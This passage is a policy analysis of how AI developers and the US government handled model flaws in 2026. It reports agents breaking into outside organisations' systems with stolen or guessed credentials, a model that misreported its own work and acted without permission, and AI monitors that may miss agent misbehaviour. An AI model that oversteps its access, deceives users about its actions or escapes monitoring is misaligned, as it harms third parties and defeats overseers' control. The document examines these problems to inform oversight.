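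The Gold Eagle clearinghouse doesn't approve models, which weakens the criticism that Anthropic should have waited for it before launching Fable 5.

### Agents that broke into outside systems

Over the summer, several developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests, although no user had jailbroken the models. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the main cases.

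| Developer | What happened | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its AI entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, with stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability | Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and OpenAI took responsibility about a week later, on 21 July |
| Anthropic | Claude broke into three organisations | Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced the result on 30 July |
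| Meta | Its Muse model broke into another company after a misconfigured test gave it internet access | Meta disclosed it on 5 August |
| Google | Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, by guessing passwords in one case and finding exposed credentials in the other two | Google disclosed it on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked |

These cases combined two flaws. The first was a test environment that let a model reach the internet by mistake, an ordinary engineering fault that staff can usually correct. The second was a harmful tendency in the model, which went on to attack a real company. Such a tendency is much harder to remove. Correcting the environment protects outsiders from that test but doesn't stop the model from exceeding its authority elsewhere, such as in a product that customers use.

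Customary disclosure works poorly for such flaws because someone must notice them and tell the developer. Hugging Face noticed, but Gemini's break-ins remained undisclosed for about four months. In October two senators cited revelations that hundreds, and possibly "tens of thousands", of incidents might have occurred over several months without OpenAI's staff detecting them. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) also reports testimony to Congress by Chris Painter, president of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. He said companies now depend largely on other AI systems to monitor their agents, because there are too many agents for people to supervise. A monitor with weaknesses similar to the agent's may miss the behaviour that matters most.

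The government appears to have issued no order like the one against Anthropic after these break-ins, even though the models had entered real systems, whereas Amazon's researchers had tested Fable 5 on code they had chosen or written. Export controls restrict who receives a technology, and a company's own agent can escape a test without any foreigner using it. The government had no obvious power suited to the problem, and the companies largely decided for themselves what to repair.

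### OpenAI's decisions on its Astra models

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model that autumn, was good enough at hacking that any gap in its safeguards was dangerous. The main published evidence that the safeguards had improved came from OpenAI's own tests. CBS News reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had submitted Astra for government review. Neither OpenAI nor the government has to publish the outcome, so customers can't tell from the review whether officials found a flaw or whether OpenAI fixed one.

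OpenAI was stricter with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), published in the Wall Street Journal on 28 September, reported that the company had planned to release the model in October. It was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but OpenAI's own tests found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its authority. It didn't always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services that might be unsafe.

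*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent, and OpenAI had to balance that improvement against unauthorised behaviour. An agent that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle can be useful, but it can be dangerous if the obstacle is a restriction. After a summer of break-ins, OpenAI had good reason to treat the problem as severe.

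Beaumont calls OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra a delay, while Zeff says that OpenAI scrapped the release and would focus on making future models safer. Zeff's account implies that OpenAI didn't consider the model worth repairing. Abandoning a model may be sensible when its flaw comes from training and a better one is already in development. UK AISI has tested a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, but the test described earlier measured its hacking ability and doesn't show whether it is more honest or stays within its instructions.

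The decision is still good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a launch without a government order. Its weakness is that OpenAI itself found the flaw, set the standard and decided that the model had failed. Neither account gives the score the model needed or mentions an outside tester checking the result. Under commercial pressure, OpenAI could lower the standard for a later model without customers noticing.

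AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that on 30 September Google also withheld Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for the time being. Like Anthropic's restriction of Mythos 5, this reduces the number of people who could misuse the model, and the developer does not have to fix the model first.

### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several delays in an essay on 30 November, and press accounts disagree about which one lasts six weeks. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a six-week delay to a model's release. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the six weeks apply to training the next model, which Anthropic moved from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the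 release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also treats the training delay as separate from a pause in releases. The reading shared by Mathur and Scripps News fits the essay better, because in a passage Johnson quotes, Amodei ties the pause in releases to the company's misuse classifiers and gives no length for it.

Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because it found that these classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". It had also limited its own employees' use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. The training delay was meant to improve the protection of model weights against theft and strengthen the next model's alignment with human values. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it could last longer if progress was unsatisfactory in January.

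The company had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It also reported finding and fixing over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. As in the earlier government tests, ordinary software was easier to fix than the classifiers, which were still inadequate.

The delays were costly. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, and Amodei considered six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. But pausing new releases doesn't protect people from flaws in existing models. Anthropic had updated its Fable and Mythos models in recent months, and none of the three accounts says it withdrew any of them.

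| Decision | Flaw or concern | Who found it | Who judged it | Repair | Still available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | Strong hacking ability behind imperfect safeguards | UK AISI measured the ability | OpenAI | More refusals, by OpenAI's own tests | GPT-6 Astra |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and actions beyond its authority | OpenAI | OpenAI | None announced for this version | GPT-6 Astra |
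| Anthropic pauses new releases | Misuse classifiers below its standard | Anthropic | Anthropic | Unfinished at the end of November | Existing models |

Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted to show "that responsible practices are possible" and put pressure on competitors to follow. Johnson also notes that Amodei suggested the company wouldn't stand by while others passed it. A voluntary pause is therefore likely to be short, even if work on the classifiers needs more time, unless competitors join it or a government requires a pause.

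### Who fixes and who checks under the White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a one-page voluntary agreement with four layers:

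- Each company has controls that monitor its models during training and use, and that prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems.
- An internal team makes sure that the controls work and fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work properly.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

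The accord makes the developer responsible for fixing problems, which is sensible because only the developer can change a hosted model. The outside check is weaker because, according to Crowell & Moring's summary, the auditor's findings go to the company's board, and nobody outside the company can demand a repair or delay a release. The summary includes no definition of a serious flaw and no deadline for fixing one.

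The companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting with officials on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that by 31 December each company was to form its internal team and hire an auditor, and the companies were to announce a process for introducing the controls. They committed to minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, when they also aimed to have a board committee review compliance. An auditor hired on time may therefore have no agreed standard to audit against for its first month, although the companies could use that month to show it how their systems work.

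The signatories also plan to meet regularly to set common standards. They could agree in advance how to share reports of a jailbreak that works on several companies' models and how long to wait before publishing. But competitors risk breaking antitrust law when they coordinate, and Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs have already sued over companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. The companies could reduce that risk by agreeing on how to report and test flaws without agreeing on when to launch products.

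### Outside evaluators within the companies

Anthropic has gone further than the accord by bringing outside evaluators into the company. Johnson says that METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture have "employee-like access" to its models. Evaluators with access throughout a model's development may find problems that a test just before launch would miss. They could also retest a repair as soon as engineers finish it. UK AISI could not retest the repair to GPT-5.5 because OpenAI gave it a wrongly configured version.

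Evaluators who are given access to a model still depend on its developer. Painter told Congress that METR had investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI's invitation, and that OpenAI tightly controls who can examine its unreleased models. Evaluators can publish some findings, such as those about potentially catastrophic risks, but non-disclosure agreements restrict what they can say about the rest. An evaluator that finds an unrepaired jailbreak may therefore be unable to warn the public, and one that complains too much may not be invited back. A better contract would at least let evaluators publish totals of reported and repaired flaws, as CAISI and UK AISI could.

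In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked for wider outside testing in a letter to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser. They wanted measurable federal standards for AI security that would also cover the environments where companies train and test agents. Under their proposal, the Commerce Department's testing centre would lead this work. The centre appears to be CAISI under a new name that replaces "AI" with "Super Intelligence". The centre, the national laboratories and the Energy Department would become federal test sites, and universities and qualified private testers could also take part.

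These proposals would make flaws easier to find and their severity easier to compare across companies. They would also reduce developers' control over who tests their models. But the recommendations Johnson describes concern standards and testing, and don't require developers to fix what testers find before releasing a model.

### Proposals for a power to delay releases

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Jay Clayton, the national intelligence director, leads it with senior officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Department of War and the government's personnel office. Its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due within 120 days, around the start of February 2027.

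Clayton may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already proposed something similar, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under government supervision. Such a body could hire specialists faster than a government agency, and it could rate flaws itself instead of leaving that to the model's developer. However, the largest developers might write rules that suit themselves. Unless the body could penalise its members and a government supervisor could overrule it, it would add little to the accord.

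The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains that the task force will coordinate AI investigations and lawsuits and develop guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct and evaluating companies' compliance measures. If that guidance covers how a company handled reports of flaws, developers could have another reason to keep good records. The task force's stated concerns are mostly misuse by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters, and its published mandate does not require developers to repair models.

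Amodei asked for much stronger rules in his November essay. Developers would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed private organisations would test the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or commercial release if they found the risks unacceptable. He suggested new legislation could let the Commerce Department's testing centre decide when a pause is warranted. He preferred pauses in training to limits on computing power because companies would have a reason to build better safeguards if doing so let them resume training.

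A power to block internal use would cover the break-ins, which a review limited to product launches could miss because they happened before or outside any public release. But it would be a drastic power to give the centre, and Burns's brief time as director showed how exposed the centre is to political pressure. Congress would have to define an unacceptable risk, specify what evidence would end a pause and let companies appeal, as De Mooy recommends for reviews before release.

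Congress was already considering the FRONTIER Act, which would include internal risk management and independent evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring. Its prospects may have improved in November, when Democrats won a majority in the House. Their leader there, Hakeem Jeffries, had said in September that regulating AI would be a top priority for a Democratic majority. Any bill would still have to pass the Senate and would probably need the signature of the president, who had just endorsed self-policing.
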